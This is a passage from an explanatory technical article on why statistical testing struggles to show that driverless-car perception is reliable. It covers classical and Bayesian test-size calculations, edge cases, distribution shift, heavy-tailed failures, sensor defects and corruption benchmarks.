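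Aviation has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Software that only just meets this target fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure.

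| Copies running in parallel | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a sound decision. If testers stop at the first failure and allow a 5% chance of rejecting good software, they have a more than 50% chance of accepting software that is ten times worse. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 2%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

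Running test inputs faster than they arrive in real use helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Software that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second for each could meet the target after 1.3 years of accelerated testing. To meet the same target, a system that receives ten inputs a second, like the camera in the first section, must fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. Someone also has to determine the right answer for each test input, which for images can take longer than running the network.

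Redundancy might reduce the testing needed, but multiplying the programs' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. If three independently written programs vote and each fails on one input in a million, the vote would then fail on about 3 inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, so testers might conclude that the programs are independent and claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict.

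### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The confidence in these calculations is classical, so it describes the test and not the probability that the system meets the bound. That probability can be very different from the confidence level.

Suppose that 99 of every 100 new detectors miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and the remaining one never misses. If all 100 were tested on 30,000 pedestrians, about five of the 99 poor detectors would finish without a miss, along with the perfect one. A new detector that passes this test therefore has about an 83% probability of being a poor one, even though it has passed at 95% confidence.

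A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that people usually want. It starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates them with the test results to produce a posterior. The prior is hard to justify, and when the test shows few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on it.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how little a clean test adds. For an assessor who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability that software will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

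R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. By the same rule, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

A strong prior belief shortens the test, but most of the confidence then comes from the belief. In another of their examples, the assessor wants a 50% chance that the software will survive a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. One prior that gives this result already puts the chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds four percentage points.

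A developer's record is a weak basis for such a belief. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8% chance that the next system will fail, even assuming that the new project resembles the old ones.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

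An engineer may have good reason to say "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level" but no reason to prefer one complete prior distribution over another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for this situation, called conservative Bayesian inference.

1. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, namely a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor says nothing about how the probability is spread on either side of ε.
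2. Many priors fit this statement. The method picks the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the claimed bound p. That prior has only two points. The probability θ sits at ε, because among systems that meet the goal, one at the limit is the least likely to pass a clean test. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, because a system there violates the claim but has the best chance of passing.
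3. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief after n clean trials:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n at a required confidence c gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim in the RAND study that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. They set the engineering goal at one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence in the claim. That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

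The reduction in test miles comes almost entirely from the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so the test on its own would hardly distinguish it from a much safer one. Before the test, the assessor also has to justify 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods, but acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

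As p approaches ε, the formula's required number of trials goes to infinity. For a claim stricter than ε, no amount of failure-free testing is enough, because the stated belief gives no reason to trust any rate below ε.

Retraining can also undo much of the saving in test miles. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles and developers then release a second. If they are certain that the second is no worse, the old miles count in full. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did.

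A prior is conservative only for a particular calculation, and the most conservative prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the most conservative prior depends on the claim, the stated beliefs, the observations and the statistical model.

### Why the type of failure matters

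Test records often show only that a system failed, not whether it raised a false alarm or missed something. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how this omission can affect a safety claim. They considered a monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. Each decision has probability P of being a false positive (a needless intervention) and probability Q of being a false negative (a failure to intervene when necessary). The claim concerns the total failure rate, P + Q.

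The type of failure can be hard to determine. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, someone has to reconstruct from the records what the car would have done without braking. That takes time and depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted, so an assessor may receive only a single count that combines the types.

Salako and Muhammad assumed that the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the total failure rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. They compared pooled and separate counts when the assessor also believes either that only the total failure rate has a minimum, or that each type of failure has a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the monitor makes no errors, all four combinations require the same number of failure-free decisions.

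They then assumed that the monitor failed once and asked how many more failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence in the earlier claim. After about 900 billion failure-free decisions and one failure, an assessor who counts the types separately, with a minimum for each, needs about 10 trillion more. At ten decisions a second, that would take one car more than 30,000 years. An assessor who pools the types needs about a thousandth as many. If the assessor counts the types separately but has a minimum only for the total, one failure permanently reduces confidence to zero.

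Pooling missed and needless interventions gives the most cautious result for pooled data, but that result can still be too optimistic given what actually happened. A monitor can meet the overall target in many ways. For example, it might very rarely fail to intervene and even more rarely intervene needlessly. A needless intervention is then strong evidence against this kind of good monitor. With a minimum only for the total failure rate, the assessor can't even exclude the possibility that good monitors never intervene needlessly, in which case a single needless intervention rules them out. A pooled count doesn't record the type of failure, so the calculation treats the failure as one that a good monitor could have produced by its more common error.

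When the failure types are unknown, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible split between false positives and false negatives and use the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false positives, one of each, or two false negatives.

The direction of this result is more useful than the figure of ten trillion, which depends on the assumed minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ that nobody can measure directly. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and don't translate failures per decision into accidents.

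### When more clean data lowers confidence

All the calculations so far treat trials as independent. Salako and Muhammad also tested how much this assumption matters. In an alternative model, the chance of failure on one decision depends on the outcome of the previous one, so successes and failures can come in runs. The assessor assigns some probability to independence and the rest to this alternative. The assessor wants to support the modest claim that there is fewer than 1 failure in 100 decisions, and has a prior belief that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

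If the assessor is certain that decisions are independent, confidence keeps rising as failure-free decisions accumulate. With any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a bad system can also produce a long failure-free run while conditions stay easy. After enough failure-free decisions, that explanation can fit the data better than a good system that still fails occasionally.

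This result is a worst case over all priors that fit the stated beliefs, so it isn't a reason to stop collecting failure-free data. The two models agree for longer when the assessor is more certain of independence and of the system's quality. But the result does imply that a million consecutive frames from a sunny motorway can't replace many separate drives in different conditions. In this model, each independently started drive counts as at least one trial, so by the rule of three, 300 failure-free drives would be enough for the claim.

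### Which targets are within reach

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and for moderate reliability targets that knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles on farms or industrial sites, where a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 miles might be enough. An assessor who is 90% sure before testing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 miles needs about 830 failure-free miles, rather than the 3,000 required by the classical rule.

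Some perception tasks in aviation have targets of similar difficulty. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a system that looks for a runway sign while an aircraft taxis. Failures to confirm the sign must occur in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. To show that the system meets this limit, the classical rule requires 15,000 operations without a failure. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the system is ten times better than required, about 4,200 are enough. Either number is practical for an airline fleet or a long test programme.

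There is no fixed level at which testing stops being practical, because what testers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Looking back after almost two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who had taken 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand as their general limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment, and about whether it judged the answers correctly, then mattered more than the number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini still considered the strictest requirements impossible to demonstrate before a system went into service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level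 but also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Mathematical proof can reduce the testing that some software needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion runs, which would take three billion failure-free runs to show by sampling alone. If a proof covers all inputs except a group that occurs once in a million runs, testers need to show only that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs from that group, which takes about 3,000 failure-free runs on those inputs. Such a proof for a pedestrian detector would need a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian, which nobody has.

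Prior confidence doesn't make the strictest targets practical to test either. An assessor who is 90% sure that Butler and Finelli's flight software is ten times better than required still needs more than eight billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take one copy nearly a million years. Designers can sometimes avoid such a requirement by dividing the protection between separate systems. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow safety-critical software to be assumed to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

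Such a belief is hard to justify for rare conditions. In the earlier example, 1 pedestrian in 100,000 stands in front of a low sun on a wet road. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of people in that condition, a claim that it misses fewer than 1% needs 83 encounters without a miss instead of 300, and about 8 million recorded pedestrians instead of 30 million. But the assessor's belief has to be about people in exactly that condition, because a detector that misses only 0.1% of all pedestrians could still miss everyone who stands in front of a low sun on a wet road.

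## Edge cases and why test data miss them

The trial counts in the last section assume that trials are independent and take place under the conditions in which the car will drive. Test reports usually count frames or labelled objects, which far outnumber the separate situations in which a detector was tested. The reports also leave out every condition that never came up while the test cars were recording, including many edge cases, the rare or unusual situations that a system must still handle safely.

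### A million frames from 2,000 encounters

Suppose a test set contains one million frames from 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, each lasting 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Frames from one encounter are not independent trials, and statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors in two frames of the same encounter. If ρ is 0, the errors are unrelated and every frame counts in full. If ρ is 1, the detector is right or wrong throughout each encounter, and only the 2,000 encounters count. With ρ = 0.9, the million frames are worth

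1,000,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.9) ≈ 2,200

independent ones. If the detector missed nobody, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 misses in a million for independent frames, but about 1.4 in 1,000 for the effective sample. The second limit is 450 times looser.

Even a weak correlation between frames within an encounter greatly reduces the effective sample size when encounters are long. With ρ = 0.1, the million frames are equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones. ρ cannot be estimated from a test without any misses, because every frame has the same outcome, so the cautious choice is to count encounters instead of frames.

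Encounters from the same drive can be related too, because they share a camera, a street and the weather. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated data set that shows how much the choice of unit matters. One version has 179,926 labels for 7,299 objects in 115 half-minute scenes. If a detector found everything, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1.7 in 100,000 with labels as trials, 41 in 100,000 with objects, and about 2,600 in 100,000 with scenes. Readers cannot choose between these limits if a report gives only the number of labels.

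### New cities, seasons and cameras

The average miss rate can change with the place and season even if the detector's miss rate in each situation stays the same. Suppose it misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night. The average is 1.9%. In a northern winter, when perhaps half the pedestrians are out after dark, it rises to 5.5%.

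Researchers call a change in the inputs distribution shift. In this example only the operational profile has shifted, so testers who measured both miss rates can recalculate the average with the winter shares. That doesn't work if the rates change too, or if winter brings something the test didn't include. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rainy days or construction zones.

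Perception performance can change considerably when a system moves to another city. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, to compare object detectors trained on both cities with detectors trained on Singapore alone. On the same Boston scenes, average precision was 16.5 out of 100 after training on both cities and 10.2 after training on Singapore alone. For a network that draws a map of the road from camera images, the overlap score fell from 76.0 to 43.5.

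Part of this drop comes from having less training data, because Singapore supplies only 44% of the collection. But most of it probably reflects the unfamiliar city. When Qian and colleagues halved the Singapore data for a detector that also learned from synthetic Boston-style images, its average precision fell by 0.6 points, about a tenth of the 6.3 points that the detector lost without real Boston data. The synthetic images may have reduced the loss from halving the data.

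A test in the opposite direction suggests that one figure per city is too coarse. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained a network that plans a car's path on Boston data only. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The Boston figure may be based on very few collisions, and Singapore's scenes may be harder for any network, so the ratio between the two cities' rates is uncertain. But the two worst Singapore districts each had more than four times the collision rate of the best one.

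Shifts between weeks can be much smaller. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road-test data from a single software version. A program trained to tell which of two weeks a driving scenario came from was right 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Differences between regions were larger. The paper also notes that a detectable shift need not change every performance metric equally. A shift detected by a monitor is therefore a reason to measure the miss rate again, but it doesn't replace that measurement.

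Carmakers place cameras differently on different models, which can affect a detector's performance even when the street stays the same. Bader and colleagues simulated this by rendering identical scenes through 14 camera layouts. They trained networks on one layout, tested them on others, and found substantial changes in performance that were strongly related to the geometric difference between the layouts. A manufacturer could use that difference to predict which vehicle models need the most retesting, but a small predicted drop in performance would not show that a detector is safe on a given model.

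### What an update does to old evidence

Old trials count in full for a new software version only if assessors are certain that the update did no harm. That certainty is hard to reach with a neural network because training adjusts its internal values together. A correction for people in yellow raincoats can also change the scores the network gives to people in grey ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studies driving models that lose earlier abilities when developers train them further, with particular attention to rare scenes and objects.

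Suppose the old version of a detector found all 300,000 pedestrians in a test of independent encounters, which supports a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100,000. Engineers then run the new version on 30,000 of the same encounters, and it also misses none. That evidence alone supports a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, which is ten times weaker. To restore the old claim without trusting the update, they must run the new version on the other 270,000 encounters too.

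Rerunning stored images takes little effort compared with driving, but the recordings are no longer a fair test of the detector if developers used its errors on them to improve it. And if the update changes how the car drives, the car will approach people from angles and distances that are not in the recordings.

### Estimating what the test never met

Testers can't list the conditions they haven't met, but they can estimate how often such conditions will turn up. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Sort all observations into types and count the types that occur exactly once, called singletons. The estimate is

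probability that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ singletons / observations

This works because an encounter's type is missing from the rest of the data only if the encounter is a singleton. If we remove each encounter in turn and check whether the remaining data contain its type, the proportion that would have been new is the number of singletons divided by the total number of encounters.

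If 40 of 10,000 test encounters are singletons, each the only example of its type, about 0.4% of future encounters will be of types absent from the test. A car that has 100 encounters a day would meet one about every two and a half days. The 0.4% is the share of encounters for which the test provides no direct evidence, not a failure rate, because the detector may handle many of them correctly.

The method assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed mix of types, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Clustered frames violate this assumption and make the estimate dangerously low. If a person on stilts appears once, for 500 frames, a count of frames records that type 500 times. With enough such clusters, no singletons remain and the estimate falls to zero.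 The mix must also stay fixed, so an estimate from summer drives doesn't cover winter.

Even when the assumptions hold, 0.4% is only an estimate. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) applies the method to another problem and gives an upper limit that holds for any mix of types. With n observations and confidence 1 − β, the limit is

singletons / n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/β) / n)

For 10,000 encounters and 95% confidence, the limit is about 9.6%. Reducing the added margin to 0.4 percentage points would take more than five million encounters. The limit is loose because it has to cover every possible mix of encounters, but a safety claim based on the 0.4% alone has no such guarantee.

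The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. No pedestrian would be a new type if all pedestrians counted as one. When clothing, light, posture and background all distinguish types, nearly every encounter is the only one of its type and the estimate approaches 100%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used recordings from body-worn motion sensors to estimate a related quantity, the probability of meeting a type with too few examples in the data. Their estimate rose when they divided 14 activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement, which made 78 types. With a still finer division, the probability of meeting a type with fewer than five examples was about 95%.

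To be useful, a division of situations into types would have to group those in which the detector behaves alike, but nobody knows these groups in advance for a neural network. A type that has occurred only once has also hardly been tested.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Developers usually respond to an unexpected failure by collecting similar examples and retraining the network. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two hypothetical cases to show when this can work. In both, an automated car has one dangerous surprise every million miles, and the developers drive a billion test miles and fix every type of surprise they meet. The first case has 100 equally common types of surprise, and the second has 100,000.

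| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises, before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises of one given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of types met in a billion miles | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises, after fixes | No known type left | 1.01 million |
| Surprises of a type met only once | Practically none | About 990 of 1,000 |

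If there are 100,000 types of surprise, developers fix about 1,000 of them and the car is only 1% better. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises this way. Koopman calls this kind of distribution heavy-tailed, because the many rare types add up to a large share of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that with such a distribution, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never make the car acceptably safe.

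Developers can use the last row of the table, which follows from Koopman's figures, to tell which case they are in. It is the Good–Turing estimate applied to failures. If almost every failure in the log is of a type that occurred only once, almost every future failure will also be of a new type. A log with many repeated failures is better, provided the developers can fix them.

Ordinary objects can also appear in combinations that are missing from the training data. In his later essay, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. A network may be trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning this difference. Even five properties with ten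 possible values each give 100,000 combinations.

Koopman's calculation assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic. As a counterexample, he cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, train its cars to stop for school buses. The calculation also assumes that a fix for one type of edge case doesn't help with any other, which is pessimistic. This second assumption is the main point of dispute, since machine learning is useful precisely because networks can generalise from examples.

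### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng give one reason why learning itself gets harder for rare events. At each step, the training program uses a sample of examples to estimate how to change the network's internal values. This estimate is called the gradient. Suppose only a proportion b of the examples are safety-critical, and the contributions of the others average out to zero. The ordinary examples then add noise to the estimate without adding information.

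Liu and Feng compare the usual estimate, from all the examples, with one that sets the contributions of the ordinary examples to zero. Both are correct on average. But if the typical size of a contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is critical, then

variance with all examples ≥ (1/b) × variance with critical examples only

If one example in a million is critical, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance, so a program would need at least a million times as many examples for the same precision. Liu and Feng note that most studies of imbalanced image data involve ratios of about 100 to 1, while the ratio for safety-critical driving situations may be closer to a million to 1.

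The assumption about the size of contributions is most plausible early in training, when the network's values are still nearly random. Later, once the network handles ordinary scenes well, those scenes may add little noise. The theorem also implies that training mainly on critical examples would help. However, someone first has to find those examples, and Liu and Feng stress that the network needs near misses as well as crashes. Training this way also doesn't help with conditions that are absent from the data.

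### What the data show about the tail

Public driving datasets have far more labels for some object classes than for others. According to *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), the most common of the 18 classes in the nuScenes dataset has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. In the Argoverse 2 dataset, which has 26 classes, the ratio is 2,500 to 1.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) describes a manual search of 423,798 images from 11 driving collections for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, deer and overturned traffic rules such as temporarily invalidated signs. Each of the 30 rarest classes appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images in the training and validation parts, and some appeared in fewer than 50. In those parts, only one of the 11 collections contained all 90 classes. The search covered only the listed classes, so it did not count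 types that nobody thought to include.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used rules and a language model to search 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenarios, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. The search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that material, or roughly 0.03% of the total distance. This figure covers only scenarios that the search could detect.

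Some evidence suggests that the behaviour of road users has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme behaviour becomes rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a shifted power law, which has such a tail, describes the variation in how both people and automated cars drive. But this finding concerns how cars move, and none of these sources shows whether perception failures resemble Koopman's case with 100 types or the one with 100,000.

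### Whether larger models shrink the tail

A network that generalises well could reduce failures of many types at once, including types its developers never saw. In Koopman's case with 100,000 types of surprise, a new version that halved the rate of every type would double the distance between surprises to two million miles, a far larger gain than fixing everything found in a billion test miles. Many researchers hope to achieve this with more data or with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data, often from the internet.

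Collecting more driving data seems to be a slow way to improve performance on rare cases if nothing else is done. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) used a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to pick out scenes with rare objects. Training on these scenes improved detection of rare classes substantially compared with random selection, using only 20% of the data. This fits Liu and Feng's argument that critical examples matter more than volume. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems, attributes slow gains from additional data partly to the heavy tail of rare cases.

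Foundation models do help detect rare objects. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined lidar with two vision foundation models, one of them trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. On the rarest group of nuScenes classes, it reached an average precision of 27.6, compared with 20.0 for the best earlier method. The outside knowledge mattered, because average precision fell to 12.2 when a detector trained on driving images replaced the large image model.

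The rare classes remained far behind the common ones, which scored 79.9. Average precision for children rose from 8.8 to 29.8, compared with 90.7 for adults. That gap somewhat overstates the danger, because a detector gets no credit for a child it labels as an adult, although the car would probably still brake. FOMO-3D is also too slow to run in a moving car. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings or to train smaller networks.

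Results on whole driving systems are similar. In Waymo's long-tail test, people rated possible paths for the car from 0 to 10. A model's score depends on how closely its path matches a well-rated one. Xu and colleagues report scores of about 7.5 to 8.0 for several leading entries. Further training on the long-tail scenarios raised the score of a simple model based on Google's Gemini only from 7.14 to 7.22. These averages hide bad cases, because even a path far from every rated option receives a 4. For example, five paths scoring 8.8 and one scoring 4 average 8.0.

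The newest models do better on another set of rare scenarios. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. The best, Alpamayo 2, had a mean score of 5.06, compared with 3.29 for UniAD, an older model without written reasoning. Its average distance from the reference path was 2.5 metres, compared with 10.9 for UniAD. But both models had a median score of 3.50, so the typical scenario did not improve. Across the reasoning models tested, the action a model stated differed from the one it executed in 50% to 97% of scenarios, so the written reasoning is weak evidence that a model will act correctly.

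Every scenario in these benchmarks was included because a person or a search program recognised it as rare. Better scores suggest better performance on types of scenario not yet found only to the extent that those types resemble the ones already found.

Wagner and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for automated cars is now decisions in rare situations rather than perception, and they point to the growing number of places where such cars already drive. The low scores for children and other rare classes in FOMO-3D are a reason for caution about this claim, although nuScenes is small by industry standards and companies may have much better detectors. Even if perception is no longer the main obstacle on average, a car can't make a good decision about a person it hasn't detected.

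## Sensor defects and degraded images

A car can also fail to detect a pedestrian because the image is degraded. It may miss a person who looks like thousands of others in the training data because there is a raindrop on the lens in front of them or the sun is low behind them. The problem may be in the car, in the air or in the timing between two sensors.

| Defect | What changes in the data | How long it tends to last |
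|---|---|---|
| Dirt or water on the lens | Part of every image turns blurred or dark | Until rain, a wiper or a person cleans the lens |
| Dead pixels | Single points or whole columns stay dark | Until repair |
| Wrong exposure | Dark areas lose detail, or bright areas turn white | Under a second at a tunnel exit, longer if the exposure control fails |
| Sun glare | Stray light washes out the image | Seconds to minutes |
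| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Minutes to hours |
| Lidar misalignment | Every measured point shifts by the same angle | Until recalibration |
| Time offset between sensors | The sensors describe different moments | Until the clocks agree again |

A neural network computes boxes and scores from any grid of numbers, including a badly damaged image. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which an insect was on the lens of a car's rear camera, and the software that assembled a view of the car's surroundings put a giant fly into the scene.

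### How glare and a time offset mislead a car

When a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses in front of a low sun, sunlight can scatter on a dirty windscreen and inside the camera lens, spreading a veil of light over the image. If the road behind the pedestrian has a brightness of 100 and the coat 60, the difference is 40% of the background. A veil that adds 300 to both, making them 400 and 360, reduces the difference to 10%. The network depends on such differences to find outlines, so its confidence score for the pedestrian might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard the detection.

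If the car's tracker, like the one in Salay and colleagues' example, drops an object after nine missed frames, the pedestrian disappears from the car's description of the road after 0.9 seconds and can no longer trigger braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during two seconds of glare.

A time offset between two sensors can cause errors even when both work perfectly. Suppose the lidar's clock runs 0.1 seconds behind the camera's while the car turns at 20 degrees a second. The car rotates by 2 degrees in that time, so when the software overlays the lidar points on the image, the points from a pedestrian 20 metres away land about 70 centimetres to one side, which is more than the width of a person. The pixels that show the pedestrian may then coincide with lidar points from a wall 10 metres further back. A network that combines data from the two sensors could place the pedestrian at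 30 metres, and the car would brake too late.

On a straight road, the same 0.1-second offset causes little sideways error, because a walking person moves only about 14 centimetres in that time. A test drive without sharp turns could easily fail to reveal it. A misaligned lidar causes a sideways error similar to the one in sharp turns, but on every road. One degree of misalignment shifts a point 50 metres away by 87 centimetres.

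### Why clean test data give no estimate

Developers usually record test data with well-maintained cars and discard recordings from broken sensors. Most test sets therefore contain no images from a smeared lens, so a system could have a good average score on them and still miss every object when its lens is smeared.

A test set that includes bad weather can still understate how often a detector misses pedestrians, because its ground truth is the boxes that people draw on the images. If fog hides a pedestrian from the labeller, there is no box, and the detector's failure doesn't count as a miss. Testers can avoid this by locating pedestrians with another sensor or by staging the scene so that their positions are known.

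How long a defect lasts also matters. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which last until repair, from transient faults, such as a single flipped bit, and intermittent faults, such as a lidar connection that fails only at certain temperatures. A permanent or intermittent fault can hide an object for a whole encounter.

In Salay and colleagues' calculation for a vehicle approaching a stopped car, long runs of misses were far more dangerous than scattered ones. If an electrical fault deletes 1% of frames at random and misses are independent, the chance of a dangerously long run of misses stays below 1 in 90,000 per approach. If dirt hides the stopped car throughout 1% of approaches, the average miss rate per frame rises by the same amount, but at least 1 in 100 approaches has a dangerously long run of misses.

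### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers can artificially degrade clean test images and measure how much worse a network performs. Hendrycks and Dietterich popularised this method in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. When Michaelis and colleagues applied the same corruptions to street scenes and everyday photographs that year, standard object detectors kept only about 30% to 60% of their original performance. Others later extended the method to lidar.

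In 2023, Dong and colleagues published a 3D detection benchmark with 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, including weather, sensor noise, motion, and errors in the alignment and timing between sensors. They tested 24 detectors on corrupted versions of three public driving datasets. Corruptions caused by motion did the most harm across the detectors. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images, and those that combined cameras with lidar were more robust.

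These benchmarks show which defects a network handles badly, but a summary score can hide those weaknesses. Applying 15 corruptions at five strengths produces 75 damaged versions of the test set. Suppose a detector has an average precision of 0.40 on 72 of them and detects nothing in the three with the thickest fog. Its mean score is 0.384, only 4% lower than if it had scored 0.40 on all 75.

The mean also gives every damaged version the same weight, regardless of how often a car meets that condition in real use. Because each image is damaged separately, the results don't show how long the detector would keep missing a person while the same defect persists.

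### A stop sign in fog and rain

In February 2026, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, which connects degraded images with stopping distance. They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 48 km/h and ran five detectors, all trained on everyday photographs from COCO, on the camera images. At each distance, they set any "stop sign" score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores.

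To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and stay there as the car came closer. The formula for the stopping distance in metres is

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyre and road. Vassilev and colleagues used a limit of 25.55 metres, which corresponds to a dry road and a reaction time of about one second.

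Vassilev and colleagues ran 972 scenarios, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, and four levels of obstruction. They ran another 1,056 with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Many scenarios passed. Among the weather and light settings, dense fog and a low sun or night had the largest effect. The paper describes four failures from the first set in detail. In all four, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign.

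| Conditions, with the ambulance | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance from the sign when the score reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | About 0 | About 13.5 m |
| Rainy night | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Rainy day | About 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |

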